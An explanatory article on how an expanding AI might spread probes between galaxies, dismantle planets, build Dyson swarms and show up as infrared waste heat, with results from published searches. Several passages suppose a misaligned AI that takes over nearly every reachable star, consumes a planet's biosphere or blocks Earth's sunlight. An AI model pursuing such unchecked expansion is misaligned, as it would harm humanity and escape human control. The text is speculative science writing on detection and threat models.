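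The copying machine weighs 30 grams, including its AI and its manipulator arms. An acorn weighing as little as one gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg use the 500 tons of Freitas's design as an upper limit on the machine's weight.

Braking is harder, because the probe has to carry the fuel. The relativistic rocket equation is

Δv/c = tanh(u ln(m₀/m₁)),

where Δv is the change in speed, c is the speed of light, u is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass left afterwards. For fission, u is about 0.04. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light then takes a rocket of 31 tons, a million times heavier than what it delivers. From a tenth of the speed of light, a rocket about 12 times heavier would do.

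Dust is the other hazard. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. A probe with cross-section A that travels a distance d through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit volume survives with probability e^(−dAρ). Armstrong and Sandberg assume the probe can fold down to one square centimeter, and find that about one in 31 would survive the longest journey. They therefore propose sending 40 to each galaxy, which by their figures leaves about a 27% chance of missing the most distant ones. At lower speeds, two probes per galaxy would be enough.

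To power the launches, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. They start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface. A third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, and a tenth of that energy goes into throwing material off the planet, which takes 9 megajoules per kilogram. Half the material is good enough for collectors, and processing it and putting it in orbit takes five years. The new collectors send power back, so the next round goes faster.

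These assumptions imply that one square kilometer of collectors supplies enough energy to build roughly 670 more in five years. Six rounds of this growth would be enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance. Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation gives 31 years and 85 days, with most of Mercury dismantled in the last four years. The exact efficiencies make little difference because growth this fast makes up for a slow start within a few rounds.

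Armstrong and Sandberg then worked out how many galaxies the probes could reach before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range, and how long the swarm would need to power all the launches.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes |
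| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

With the 500-ton machine, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's power, which is still short compared with flights of billions of years. Each arriving machine would build its own swarm and send probes directly to the stars around it, so two or three generations could take over nearly every star in reach. An AI worried about its copies drifting from its goal would prefer this to thousands of short hops.

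Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the weakest. They assume that the fission rocket extracts 90% of the available energy, though reactor designs at the time extracted a little over 50%. At 50%, each probe would weigh about 3,400 tons. The rocket also has to consume its own reactor until only 30 grams remain, and a chain reaction would stop well before that. But slowing 30 kilograms to a stop instead of 30 grams would raise the launch time only from half an hour to about three weeks. They say that ten times as much dust would make it hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. By their formula, however, the same number of probes would still be enough for one to travel a tenth of the distance, which is more than a billion light-years.

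The launcher looks like a bigger problem. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated a probe at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel 14 million kilometers long to bring it to half the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention lasers and particle beams, which need no barrel, but they don't design either for a 35-ton probe.

Spacecraft may be able to travel between galaxies without huge launchers. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) proposes swinging them around small black holes that orbit the giant one at a galaxy's center. The craft would leave at about a tenth of the speed of light and take about 25 million years to reach Andromeda. The paper concludes that technological civilizations must be rare, at most about one per hundred galaxies like ours, unless it is impossible to rebuild intelligent beings from digital data.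 That exception seems unlikely to apply to AI, since people already copy AI systems between computers as files.

If travel between galaxies is possible, far more species could reach us. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have arrived by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched 5 billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, the number is 388 million. So even if only one galaxy in a million had produced an expanding AI by 2 billion years ago, we should expect two or three of these AIs to have had time to get here at half the speed of light.

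### What nobody has built yet

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) calls self-replication a near-term capability for humanity. It may arrive before interstellar propulsion, which might itself be practical within half a century. An earlier paper, *Self replicating probes in SETI*, describes the technology as "under development and imminent" and reports a way to 3D-print the circuits of a neural network. Ellery works at a research center devoted to self-replication, and this timetable seems optimistic because printing a circuit is much easier than running a factory that makes all its own parts from rock, including the printers.

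Ivliev thinks partial copying would be enough, with probes that repair themselves, reuse old parts and build two or three successors each. Components that are hard to make, such as computer chips, could be brought from home. But each probe can carry only a limited number, so the supply would run out after a few generations unless a factory along the way could make more.

Companies are planning large amounts of computing in orbit. In June 2026 SpaceX unveiled AI1, a satellite designed to carry about 120 kilowatts of computing, and it has proposed a constellation of up to a million satellites. Google and Blue Origin have their own projects. These are still ambitions, and because people would build the satellites on Earth, an AI running on them could not make more by itself.

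Nobody has yet demonstrated fast interstellar flight or a self-copying machine. No spacecraft has reached even 1% of the speed of light or stopped at another star. Antimatter rockets and the machines that would take Mercury apart are still theoretical.

High speed is the easiest of these to do without. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that ships moving at 30 kilometers per second, which today's probes can reach, could still fill the Galaxy within about a billion years. But a 10-light-year trip at that speed takes 100,000 years, so the ships would have to keep working far longer than the longest-lived spacecraft so far, which have lasted about half a century.

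## Would we notice planets being taken apart?

An AI that reached another star would need raw material there. The star holds nearly all the system's mass, but mostly as hot hydrogen and helium deep in a strong gravitational field. Planets are easier to mine. Mercury, for example, has about 140 times the mass of the asteroid belt. It is mostly metal and rock, and sunlight there is almost seven times as strong as on Earth.

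### What a planet costs

The least energy that can take a planet apart is its gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull all its pieces away from one another. For a ball of uniform density, this is

U = 3GM²/5R,

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass and R is its radius. For Mercury, U is about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 1.3 hours. Earth would take about a week of the Sun's output. Jupiter would take roughly two centuries, so an AI that only wanted Jupiter out of the way would do better to throw it out of the solar system. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, puts the energy for that at decades of sunlight.

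If Mercury were dismantled and spread over a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun, its mass would come to about 1.2 kilograms per square meter, enough for a sheet of iron 0.15 millimeters thick.

Real machinery would waste most of the energy. At the efficiencies Armstrong and Sandberg assume, only one joule of sunlight in 30 goes into lifting material off the planet, which raises the time to about 40 hours for Mercury and 200 days for Earth. These times assume that the AI has already surrounded the star with collectors. With only solar panels covering Mercury's sunlit side, dismantling Mercury would take about ten million years, so the 31-year scheme described earlier uses each new batch of collectors to power further mining.

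Heat may be a tighter limit than energy, as the blogger thequantummilkman argues in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. A planet with surface area A and temperature T can radiate at most

P = σAT⁴,

where σ is a constant of nature. If the swarm sent the Sun's whole output to Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to get rid of it. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 K, and rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K. Suppose that the planet has to radiate one joule of waste heat for every joule that lifts material. Dismantling Mercury would then take at least 53 years at 4,000 K and 850 years at 2,000 K. Earth would take about 15,000 years at 2,000 K. If only a tenth of the energy did the lifting and the rest heated the planet, all these times would be nine times longer.

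Smaller bodies are much easier to keep cool while they are taken apart. At a given density, binding energy grows with the fifth power of the radius and surface area only with the square, so the time needed to dismantle a body at a given surface temperature grows with the cube. An object a tenth as wide as Mercury would take a thousandth as long.

An AI might not need to take apart a planet to surround the Sun with solar collectors. By Lacki's figures, sunlight pushes a collector away from the Sun if it weighs less than about 0.8 grams per square meter. The asteroid belt has enough material to cover a sphere at Earth's distance with about 8.5 grams per square meter, well above that minimum. If an AI could make collectors that light, it could leave every planet in place.

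### What would show from a distance

The mining itself would be hard to see. Mercury heated to 2,000 K would radiate less than a five-millionth of the Sun's output. Reflected light would fade as the planet shrank, but even an Earth twin reflects less than a billionth of its star's light.

The material removed from the planet would be far more conspicuous because it would have much more surface area. Half of Mercury, rolled into iron sheets half a millimeter thick, could cover two billion times the area of the planet's disk. The same mass of fine dust would cover even more. If one part in 30,000 of Mercury's mass escaped as grains a micrometer in radius and settled at Earth's distance from the Sun, the grains would intercept about 1% of the sunlight. They would warm up and glow in the infrared, as would working collectors. A careful AI might lose much less dust, since it would want to keep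 the material.

### Runaway nanomachines and a shattered planet

Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, asked what astronomers could see of a species that had wiped itself out. One of their cases resembles a misaligned AI that never leaves its home planet. Tiny machines that build copies of themselves from living matter get loose and consume the planet's biosphere. Robert Freitas estimated that such machines could convert a quarter of Earth's biomass in as little as a few weeks.

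The machines would leave dust in the air and dunes of artificial sand. Each grain casts a shadow on its neighbors, but these shadows are hidden from an observer looking from the same direction as the light, so the surface looks brighter. The Moon brightens by about 40% for this reason as it approaches full. A planet covered in the sand might brighten in the same way just before it passed behind its star. Stevens and colleagues estimate that rain and rivers would need several thousand years to carry the sand to the seabed. They expect the signs of a nuclear war to last up to five years and those of an engineered plague to last one to 30 years.

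Several thousand years is still very short in astronomical terms. If an Earth twin brightened by 40%, the combined light of planet and star would change by about two parts in ten billion, far too little for present telescopes to detect. Ordinary dust also has the same effect, as the Moon shows.

Stevens and colleagues also consider a civilization that blows up a planet. This would release about 10³² joules, a trillion times less than a supernova but as much as the Sun radiates in several days. They expect a burst of gamma rays and an afterglow, which astronomers would have perhaps a few days to catch. The debris would then form a ring around the star. According to the paper's text, the ring would last several centuries, but the summary table gives only an upper limit of 100,000 years. Most of the debris would be ordinary silicate rock, so astronomers who found the ring probably couldn't tell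 that it had once been a planet. An AI that wanted the planet's material would have no reason to blow the planet up, and removing the material over years would produce no such flash.

### Nature breaks planets too

Dust around a star is poor evidence that planets are being deliberately taken apart, because natural collisions between planets or asteroids also produce it. In an extreme debris disk, dust turns at least 1% of the star's light into infrared. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) lists three likely causes of such disks: giant impacts while rocky planets are still forming, planetary orbits that become unstable later, and collisions between planets and their own moons.

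Surprisingly little rock can produce such a disk. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (Torlakcik, 2026) describes a dim star about 410 light-years away with an infrared glow equal to about 2.2% of its light. If the glow comes from dust, the dust is at roughly 300 to 350 K and lies much closer to the star than Mercury does to the Sun. One asteroid about 75 kilometers across, ground into micrometer grains, could supply all the dust. The glow might instead come from a distant galaxy almost exactly behind the star, which the WISE infrared telescope could not have distinguished from it.

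Even a sudden change is not a clear sign of technology. Torlakcik mentions the star TYC 8241-2652-1, which lost the strong infrared glow of its dust. Carl Melis and colleagues reported in 2012 that the glow had faded by a factor of about 30 in less than two years, and nobody knows for certain where the dust went.

White dwarfs, the small, dense remnants of stars like the Sun, can also pull asteroids and planets apart. When a body comes too close, the white dwarf's gravity pulls much harder on its near side than on its far side, and the body breaks up. In 2015 Andrew Vanderburg and colleagues reported fragments passing in front of the white dwarf WD 1145+017 about every four and a half hours and blocking up to 40% of its light. From a distance, this looks a lot like a planet being taken apart on purpose.

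Repeated observations might help distinguish a growing swarm from dust left by an impact. The dust should appear suddenly and then thin out, whereas the swarm should block more light every year. But we would have to be watching at the right time. Suppose every star's planets are dismantled once, over 1,000 years, at a random time in the past 10 billion years. If we watched 100,000 stars, we would have only a 1% chance of seeing this happen at even one of them.

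An expanding AI would not dismantle planets at random dates. If it filled the Galaxy in 6 million years, it would be dismantling planets around about 17 million stars at any given time, so astronomers living then would have a good chance of noticing. But 6 million years is only 0.06% of 10 billion years. If the swarms lasted, they would be much easier to find than the dismantling.

### How an abandoned swarm destroys itself

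Lacki calculated what happens to a swarm when nothing steers it any longer. The collectors have to pass over every part of the star to catch all its light, so their orbits tilt in all directions and tend to cross. In a thick shell of random orbits, the average time before a collector hits another is about

t = T/(2πα),

where T is the time a collector takes to orbit the star and α is the covering fraction, the share of the starlight that the swarm intercepts. A complete swarm at Earth's distance has T = 1 year and α = 1, so t is about two months.

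The swarm would not last even that long. Its collectors would collide at about 30 kilometers per second, and Lacki estimates that objects somewhat tougher than today's satellites shatter at about 0.3 kilometers per second. Fragments from the first crashes are too small to destroy another collector, but each one that hits a collector digs out a crater and throws off larger pieces that can. In Lacki's simulations, this chain reaction destroys the swarm much sooner than the average time to a collision would suggest. The table gives the results for complete swarms with random orbits, each at the distance where sunlight is as strong as on Earth.

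| Star | Distance (Earth to Sun = 1) | Average time to a collision | Time until the swarm is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red dwarf | 0.032 | 18 hours | 9 minutes |
| Like the Sun | 1 | 2 months | 2 days |
| Twice the Sun's mass | 7.1 | 2 years | 80 days |
| Red giant | 14 | 8.5 years | 2.3 years |

Lacki thinks a swarm meant to last would use circular belts instead of random orbits, with each belt tilted slightly more than the one inside it so that neighboring collectors moved almost together. Other bodies would still gradually disturb the belts until they crossed. Jupiter would wreck a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun within a few hundred thousand years. Uneven heating by sunlight and the pull of passing stars would also shift the orbits. Lacki concludes that most untended swarms would be gone within a few million years.

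Sparser structures can last longer. With about 340 Earth-sized screens at Earth's distance from the Sun, observers in every direction could see one cross the Sun. Even with random orbits, each screen would avoid a collision for about a million years on average, but once collisions began, the chain reaction could finish in about 40,000 years. If every Sun-like star had such a set of screens once in its life and nobody maintained them, only about one in 20,000 of those stars would have them now.

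As a swarm broke up, its fragments would briefly hide the star behind thick dust. A collector a meter thick, ground into micrometer grains, could shade several hundred thousand times its original area. But the grains would keep colliding, and light from a star like the Sun would blow the smallest out of the system in about one orbit. Around faint stars, the fragments would wear down to hot gas, which might eventually condense into dust and new planets. In either case, Lacki expects almost nothing recognizable to remain.

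### Looking for a dead AI

So we could probably find a defunct AI's swarm only if the AI had stopped working within the last few million years. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) suggests that astronomers may have found no Dyson structures because they are looking at the wrong time. This would be a good explanation if AIs usually broke down soon after building their swarms. An AI could expand and still leave nothing for us to see, which would make premise 4 false even if premise 3 were true.

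The argument that collisions would destroy a swarm of solar collectors doesn't work for an AI that keeps running. Lacki suggests that self-copying repair machines could collect the fragments and turn them into new collectors. The collectors could correct their orbits without fuel by reflecting sunlight. An AI that could take Mercury apart should be able to do this, and its swarm might then last as long as its star.

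For an AI that spread widely to escape notice, its swarms would also have to fail at nearly every star. Lacki imagines a wave of building with a wave of destruction close behind, so that only a thin shell of swarms exists at any moment. This requires swarms to fail in less time than the AI takes to cross the Galaxy. Survivors must also not return and rebuild, and they might lack the material to do so if the first builders had used up the planets.

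Missing planets would outlast every other sign of an expansion. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) argues that intelligent life could eventually take apart Jupiter-sized planets and even stars, so that an invaded galaxy would begin to disappear. Lacki gives a less extravagant reason to remove planets, which is that their gravity disturbs swarms of structures orbiting a star. If the swarms later failed, the galaxy could be left with hardly any planets where life could start again.

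We can't easily recognize a system whose planets have been taken apart. Planets can eject one another naturally, and our surveys miss most small ones. Only about one Earth twin in 200 passes in front of its star as seen from Earth. Showing that planets are still there is easier. Astronomers have confirmed more than 6,000 around other stars, so those systems had not been stripped of all their planets when the light we see left them. But an AI that needed only asteroids could have been there and left the planets intact.

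## Why would a star-harvesting AI glow in the infrared?

An AI that built its swarm from asteroids and left the planets alone would still give off heat. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and they overheat if they can't get rid of it. If an AI used a star's whole output to calculate the digits of pi, its computers would radiate as much power as the star, but as infrared instead of visible light.

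In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson proposed looking for this heat. He was thinking of living beings who needed more room, and pointed out that an industry growing 1% a year becomes a trillion times larger within 3,000 years, a very short time in the life of a star. Using the mass of Jupiter, such beings could build a shell two or three meters thick at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. From outside, it would be a dark object at 200 to 300 K, radiating mostly at wavelengths of around 10 micrometers. Earth's atmosphere lets through radiation between 8 and 12 micrometers, so astronomers could begin the search with the telescopes they already had.

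Some readers thought Dyson meant a solid shell. He corrected them the same year, explaining that he had meant a swarm of objects on independent orbits (Wright 2020, *Dyson Spheres*). A solid shell ten meters thick and as dense as water would buckle under the star's gravity unless it were about a billion times stiffer than any known material.

### Could an AI store the energy or beam it away?

An AI could avoid glowing for a while by storing the energy it collects. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) notes that chemical storage holds only about one electronvolt per atom. At that density, the Sun would fill a battery with the mass of Jupiter in about 15 years. Lifting matter against gravity stores more, but even taking the whole Sun apart would store only about 30 million years of its output. Only turning energy into matter would store enough. A billion years of sunlight would make about 22 Earth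 masses of matter and antimatter, and Wright considers antimatter production a plausible use for a swarm.

The AI could also send the energy away with lasers or radio transmitters. Unlike a battery, a beam never fills up. But starlight carries entropy, a measure of disorder that can't decrease overall. A laser beam carries almost none, and neither does newly made antimatter, so the entropy has to leave as heat. The share of the energy that can avoid becoming heat is at most

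1 − T/T★,

where T is the temperature at which the swarm gives off its heat and T★ is the temperature of the star's surface. Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, calculate that this share is 95% for a swarm at 290 K around a star at 5,800 K. Perfect beaming could therefore make the swarm 20 times fainter in the infrared, but at least 5% of the energy would still come out as heat. The exceptions are machines that shed their heat as neutrinos or by some means unknown to physics, which a search for infrared radiation would miss.

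### How hot would a swarm be?

Suppose a complete swarm absorbs all of a star's light and radiates only outward. Once its temperature is steady, it gives off as much power as it absorbs:

L = 4πR²σT⁴,

where L is the star's power, R is the swarm's distance from the star, T is its temperature and σ is the same constant of nature that limited how fast a planet could shed heat. Solving for the temperature gives

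T = (L / 4πσR²)^(1/4).

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At Earth's distance, each square meter of the swarm would receive 1,361 watts and would have to be at 394 K (121°C) to radiate that much. A hot surface's brightest wavelength, in micrometers, is about 2,898 divided by its temperature in kelvins, so the swarm would be brightest near 7 micrometers, whereas the Sun is brightest at about 0.5.

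A larger swarm spreads the same power over a larger area, so its temperature falls with the square root of its distance from the star. At four times the distance, it is half as hot. *Dyson spheres on H–R diagram* (Amiri, 2026) applies this rule to dim stars. The table compares complete swarms around the Sun with swarms around one of Amiri's examples, a red dwarf with a surface temperature of 3,300 K.

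| Distance (Earth to Sun = 1) | Temperature around the Sun | Brightest wavelength around the Sun | Temperature around the red dwarf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 630 K | 4.6 micrometers | 178 K |
| 1 (Earth) | 394 K | 7.4 micrometers | 111 K |
| 2 | 278 K | 10 micrometers | 79 K |
| 5.2 (Jupiter) | 173 K | 17 micrometers | 49 K |
| 30 (Neptune) | 72 K | 40 micrometers | 20 K |

Collectors in a sparse swarm are cooler than those in a dense one because they can radiate heat in every direction. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a spherical collector settles at 278 K, because it absorbs sunlight over its cross-section but radiates from its whole surface, which is four times as large. A flat panel that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides reaches 331 K. In a dense swarm, heat radiated inward soon hits another collector, so all of it must eventually escape from the outside of the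 swarm. This helps explain why published temperatures differ. Wright gives 390 K for a complete swarm at Earth's distance, while Wright and colleagues use 250 to 290 K, which fits a sparse swarm better.

A cooler swarm can get more useful work out of the same starlight, but further gains soon require far more radiating surface. Cooling the swarm from 290 K to 29 K raises its maximum efficiency from 95% to 99.5% but takes 10,000 times as much surface. Wright and colleagues therefore expect temperatures between 150 and 600 K, although an AI that cared mainly about computing might have reasons to run its swarm much colder.

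### Dimming, flickering and extra infrared

*Project Hephaistos I* (2022) lists a faint star, changes in its brightness and waste heat among the signs of a swarm. Astronomers can work out how bright a star should look from its distance, which they measure by how its position appears to shift as Earth orbits the Sun, and its true brightness, which they estimate from its spectrum. If it looks fainter than that, something may be blocking its light. Interstellar dust also dims stars, but it dims blue light more than red, while solid collectors would dim all visible colors equally.

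The star might also flicker as collectors passed in front of it, and Dyson imagined starlight shining through "chinks in the curtain". Whether we could see this depends on the size of the collectors. Suppose randomly placed collectors cover a tenth of a Sun-like star's disk. If each is as wide as Earth, about 1,200 are in front of the star at once, and chance variations in that number change its brightness by about 0.3%. Telescopes used to find planets can detect changes of 0.01%. If each collector instead has an area of one square kilometer, about 150 billion are in front of the star, and its brightness varies by less than one part in a million. So flickering would reveal a few huge structures more easily than a swarm of small ones. Vidal and colleagues cite simulations of how structures of different shapes would change a star's light as they crossed it.

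Infrared radiation is much harder to avoid, but it doesn't always come with dimming. If we saw a narrow belt of collectors from above, we would detect its heat and still see all of the star's light. The same belt seen edge-on could block a far larger share of the light coming toward us than of the star's total light. Any one of these signs can also have a natural cause, so Dyson wanted an object to look "pathological in at least two independent modes of observation" before anyone called it artificial.

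### Keeping accounts of the energy

Wright and colleagues describe a swarm with one equation:

α + ε = γ + ν.

The left side is the power the swarm takes in and the right side is the power it gives off, all as fractions of the star's output. The covering fraction, α, is the starlight the swarm intercepts, and ε is power from any other source, such as nuclear fuel. Waste heat emitted as ordinary thermal radiation is γ, and ν is all other outgoing power, including radio signals, laser light, neutrinos and the kinetic energy of departing spacecraft.

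A swarm that runs only on starlight and turns all of it into heat has ε = ν = 0, so α = γ. An AI could also glow without dimming its star. Wright and colleagues calculate that a spinning black hole could supply about as much power as the Sun by converting one Jupiter mass into energy at 40% efficiency over 5 billion years, which would make ε ≈ 1 even if α were zero.

Now take a swarm at 300 K that intercepts a tenth of a Sun-like star's light and uses no other energy source. With α = γ = 0.1, the star's visible light falls to 90%, a loss of −2.5 log₁₀(0.9) = 0.11 magnitudes. (A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness.) At wavelength λ, the brightness of star and swarm together, compared with that of the bare star, is

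(1 − α) + γ(T★/T)⁴ × B(λ, T)/B(λ, T★),

where B(λ, T) is the brightness of a perfectly black surface at that wavelength and temperature. With T★ = 5,772 K and T = 300 K, this gives the following results.

| Wavelength | Brightness compared with the bare star | Change in magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible light | 0.90 | 0.11 fainter |
| 3.4 micrometers | 0.91 | 0.10 fainter |
| 4.6 micrometers | 1.2 | 0.19 brighter |
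| 12 micrometers | 60 | 4.4 brighter |
| 22 micrometers | 210 | 5.8 brighter |

The total power is unchanged, but the infrared brightness rises so much because the star itself emits less than a thousandth of its light at wavelengths longer than 10 micrometers. Even a swarm that intercepted only 0.1% of the star's light would triple the brightness at 22 micrometers, while dimming the visible light by about 0.001 magnitudes.

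The calculation assumes that the collectors leave the star unchanged. If they reflected much of the light back, they would heat its surface. Wright calculates that if a swarm at Earth's distance reflected a third of the light reaching it, absorbed a third and let a third through, the star's surface would have to give off 50% more light than before. A swarm that returned enough energy could also make the star expand and cool.

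### When the swarms fill a galaxy

The same equation works for a galaxy, where α is the share of its starlight that the swarms intercept. If α is 0.5, the AI might have half covered every star, or completely covered the stars that supply half the light. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, but about 70% of the stars in the Milky Way are red dwarfs, which are dim and last for trillions of years. An AI with a very long-term project might cover only red dwarfs, taking most of a galaxy's stars while intercepting little of its light.

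Across a whole galaxy, the flickering of individual stars would average out. *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) models the combined light that would remain. Swarms catch starlight before it reaches the galaxy's gas and dust, so the dust's natural glow fades as the swarms' glow grows. Covering every kind of star equally dims the galaxy without changing its visible color. If swarms hid half the starlight, an estimate of the stars' mass based on their light would be about half the true figure. The covered stars would still exert gravity, so the motions of the stars could reveal the error. But such estimates are rough, and the discrepancy would stand out only if α, the fraction of starlight the swarms capture, were above about 0.4.

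In an old galaxy without dust, most of the light comes from red giants at about 4,000 K. Swarms at 300 K that absorb 10% of the starlight (α = 0.1) would make such a galaxy about 22 times as bright at 12 micrometers. But the dust in a typical spiral galaxy already produces about that much infrared radiation, and the dustiest galaxies can look as if α were 0.4.

### Dust, young stars and black holes

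Dust absorbs starlight and gives off infrared radiation, as a swarm would. Stars form inside dusty clouds, dust surrounds old giant stars, and a distant dusty galaxy can look like a single point of light. Dyson later said, in remarks quoted by BBVA OpenMind, that his proposed search had failed because natural infrared sources were so abundant. Measuring an object's distance helps distinguish a nearby Sun-like star from a giant or a galaxy much farther away.

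Debris disks are harder to rule out because astronomers describe them by the same two numbers they would use for a swarm, the temperature and the share of starlight turned into infrared. Most disks turn less than 1% of the light into infrared and surround stars less than a billion years old. A strong glow around an old star is therefore a better candidate for a swarm, though a recent collision between planets could also cause one.

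The spectrum can help distinguish a swarm from natural dust. Small rock grains have silicate features near 10 and 18 micrometers, and soot-like molecules between the stars produce their own bands. A swarm should have a smooth spectrum. Wright and colleagues argue that, for a given radiating area and amount of heat, a smooth thermal spectrum carries away the most entropy, so any other spectrum would mean that the machines had failed to extract all the usable energy. Neither a smooth spectrum nor one with dust features would be conclusive, because large grains show little or no silicate feature, and an AI still taking planets apart might surround its swarm with rock dust.

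**Far-infrared color** distinguishes a warm swarm from most of the dust in a galaxy, which is only 15 to 50 K. If the two are equally bright in the middle infrared, the dust should be about 100 times as bright as the swarm in the far infrared. Curtis and colleagues used this test on NGC 7592, a pair of merging galaxies. When they added far-infrared measurements, the part of the glow that their model had attributed to swarms turned out to come from material at about 53 K, the temperature of ordinary dust.

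Dust between the stars comes mixed with gas, so gas provides another check. A galaxy that glowed in the infrared but had unusually little carbon monoxide would be suspicious, as would one whose hydrogen light showed no reddening. Without dust, hydrogen's red line is about 2.86 times as bright as its blue-green line. Dust raises this ratio by absorbing more of the blue-green light, while swarms around individual stars would leave it unchanged. In simulations by Curtis and colleagues, this test distinguished swarms from dust across a whole population of galaxies but rarely did so for a single galaxy. Even when swarms blocked half the starlight, one measurement typically separated the two explanations by only about one standard deviation.

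An active galactic nucleus is perhaps the best natural imitation of a swarm. Matter falling toward a giant black hole heats the surrounding dust to hundreds of kelvin, and the dust's glow can look almost as smooth as a swarm's. When Curtis and colleagues allowed for swarms in the galaxy M77, which has such a nucleus, their model assigned 18% of the starlight to swarms at 478 K and left almost no role for the black hole. Their statistical test still did not favor swarms. When they removed the center of the galaxy from the data, the share of starlight assigned to swarms fell to 10%, about two standard deviations from zero. Heat from swarms throughout a galaxy should follow the stars, so a glow concentrated at the center suggests a black hole. X-rays, radio emission or a glow that changes from year to year would also suggest one.

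### What could we learn about the builder?

If a source passed all these tests, we could calculate how much power the swarm gave off as heat from its infrared brightness and distance, and estimate its radiating surface area from its temperature. If the swarm gave off more power as heat (γ) than it absorbed as starlight (α), the builder would have another source of energy. If it absorbed more than it gave off, the builder would be storing energy or sending it elsewhere, perhaps to power a fleet of probes, though the launches to other galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would take only hours. But we could measure α only from our own direction, and Wright counts eleven unknown properties of a star and its swarm, with at most six measurements to determine them.

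A swarm's temperature would be a weak clue to whether its builder was alive. Dyson chose 200 to 300 K because he was imagining a habitable shell, but Wright and colleagues expect roughly 300 K from machines as well, because most metals and rocks are solid at that temperature and complex molecules can form. A swarm at 600 K would be too hot for life like ours, but living beings might have built it and stayed on their planet.

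A thousand competing AIs could produce the same infrared glow as one, so the heat would not show that the builder was a single agent with a plan. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) suggests that a swarm might grow from the energy demands of many independent groups.

We could not tell from another star whether a swarm's builder had spared its home planet, which might have helped us identify a misaligned AI. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit, for example, would end photosynthesis here unless its builder left a gap for sunlight. For a swarm at Mercury's distance, a gap wide enough to leave the whole Sun visible from Earth would take up only about one part in 70,000 of the swarm.

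## Have searches found such structures around stars in our Galaxy?

No search has yet confirmed a swarm around any star. Several have produced candidates, but astronomers have explained most of the best ones as dust or galaxies far behind the star.

### Early searches and Boyajian's star

The Infrared Astronomical Satellite (IRAS) mapped nearly the whole sky in 1983 and recorded about 250,000 sources. In 2009 the physicist Richard Carrigan searched them mainly for complete swarms, which would hide their stars and leave only a smooth infrared glow. According to *Project Hephaistos I*, Carrigan concluded from the sources' brightness at three wavelengths that fewer than one in 10,000 of them could be complete swarms with temperatures of 150 to 500 K. He also examined the spectra of about 11,000 sources and called 16 of them "somewhat interesting". IRAS could not measure distances, which would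 have helped to rule out dusty giant stars.

The most famous candidate is KIC 8462852, a star that dimmed irregularly while NASA's Kepler telescope observed it from 2009 to 2013. Volunteers looking for planets in the data noticed the dips. The star lost about 15% of its brightness in 2011 and more than 20% in 2013, whereas a planet the size of Jupiter would have blocked less than 1%. Tabetha Boyajian and colleagues reported the dips in 2015 and thought comet fragments were the most likely cause. Jason Wright and colleagues pointed out that a swarm of very large structures could also produce irregular dips.

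Infrared telescopes found no excess heat from the star, which counted against a large swarm of collectors but not against a narrow belt seen edge-on. The color of the dimming was a better test. In 2017 Boyajian and a large team observed four new dips of between 1% and 2.5%, in which blue light faded more than red. This pointed to fine dust rather than solid collectors.

Kepler observed in a single broad band, so nobody knows whether the star dimmed more at some wavelengths than others during the much deeper dips of 2011 and 2013. Dust could explain those dips too, and it would be odd if one star had both dust and megastructures passing in front of it. Astronomers still disagree about where the dust comes from.

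### Project Hephaistos

Carrigan's search was poorly suited to finding partial swarms, because their stars would still shine brightly in visible light. Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for partial swarms by combining infrared measurements from WISE with data from Gaia, a European space telescope that measures the distances of stars. Astronomers can use a star's distance to work out its true brightness, and from that predict the infrared color it should have if it is an ordinary star.

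*Project Hephaistos I* calculated how swarms of different temperatures and covering fractions would change a star's brightness and color. It then counted every star that differed from an ordinary star by at least that much in all four WISE bands. The nearest sample contained about 266,000 stars within 326 light-years. Five of them looked as if a 300 K swarm covered at least 90% of the star. All five lay in clouds of gas and dust and were probably young stars. No large star-forming region is that close, and later Gaia data put at least four of the five much farther away.

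In 2024 Matías Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues looked for individual candidates among about 5 million stars. They added newer Gaia data and 2MASS, a near-infrared survey of the whole sky. They made 220,745 models by adding imaginary swarms to 265 real stars, then compared these models with each star that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometers. Further tests removed stars whose infrared light probably had another source.

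| Requirement | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within 980 light-years, with Gaia, 2MASS and WISE data | about 5 million |
| WISE detections at both 12 and 22 micrometers | about 320,000 |
| Brightness within 0.2 magnitudes of a swarm model | 11,243 |
| No nebula around the star, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
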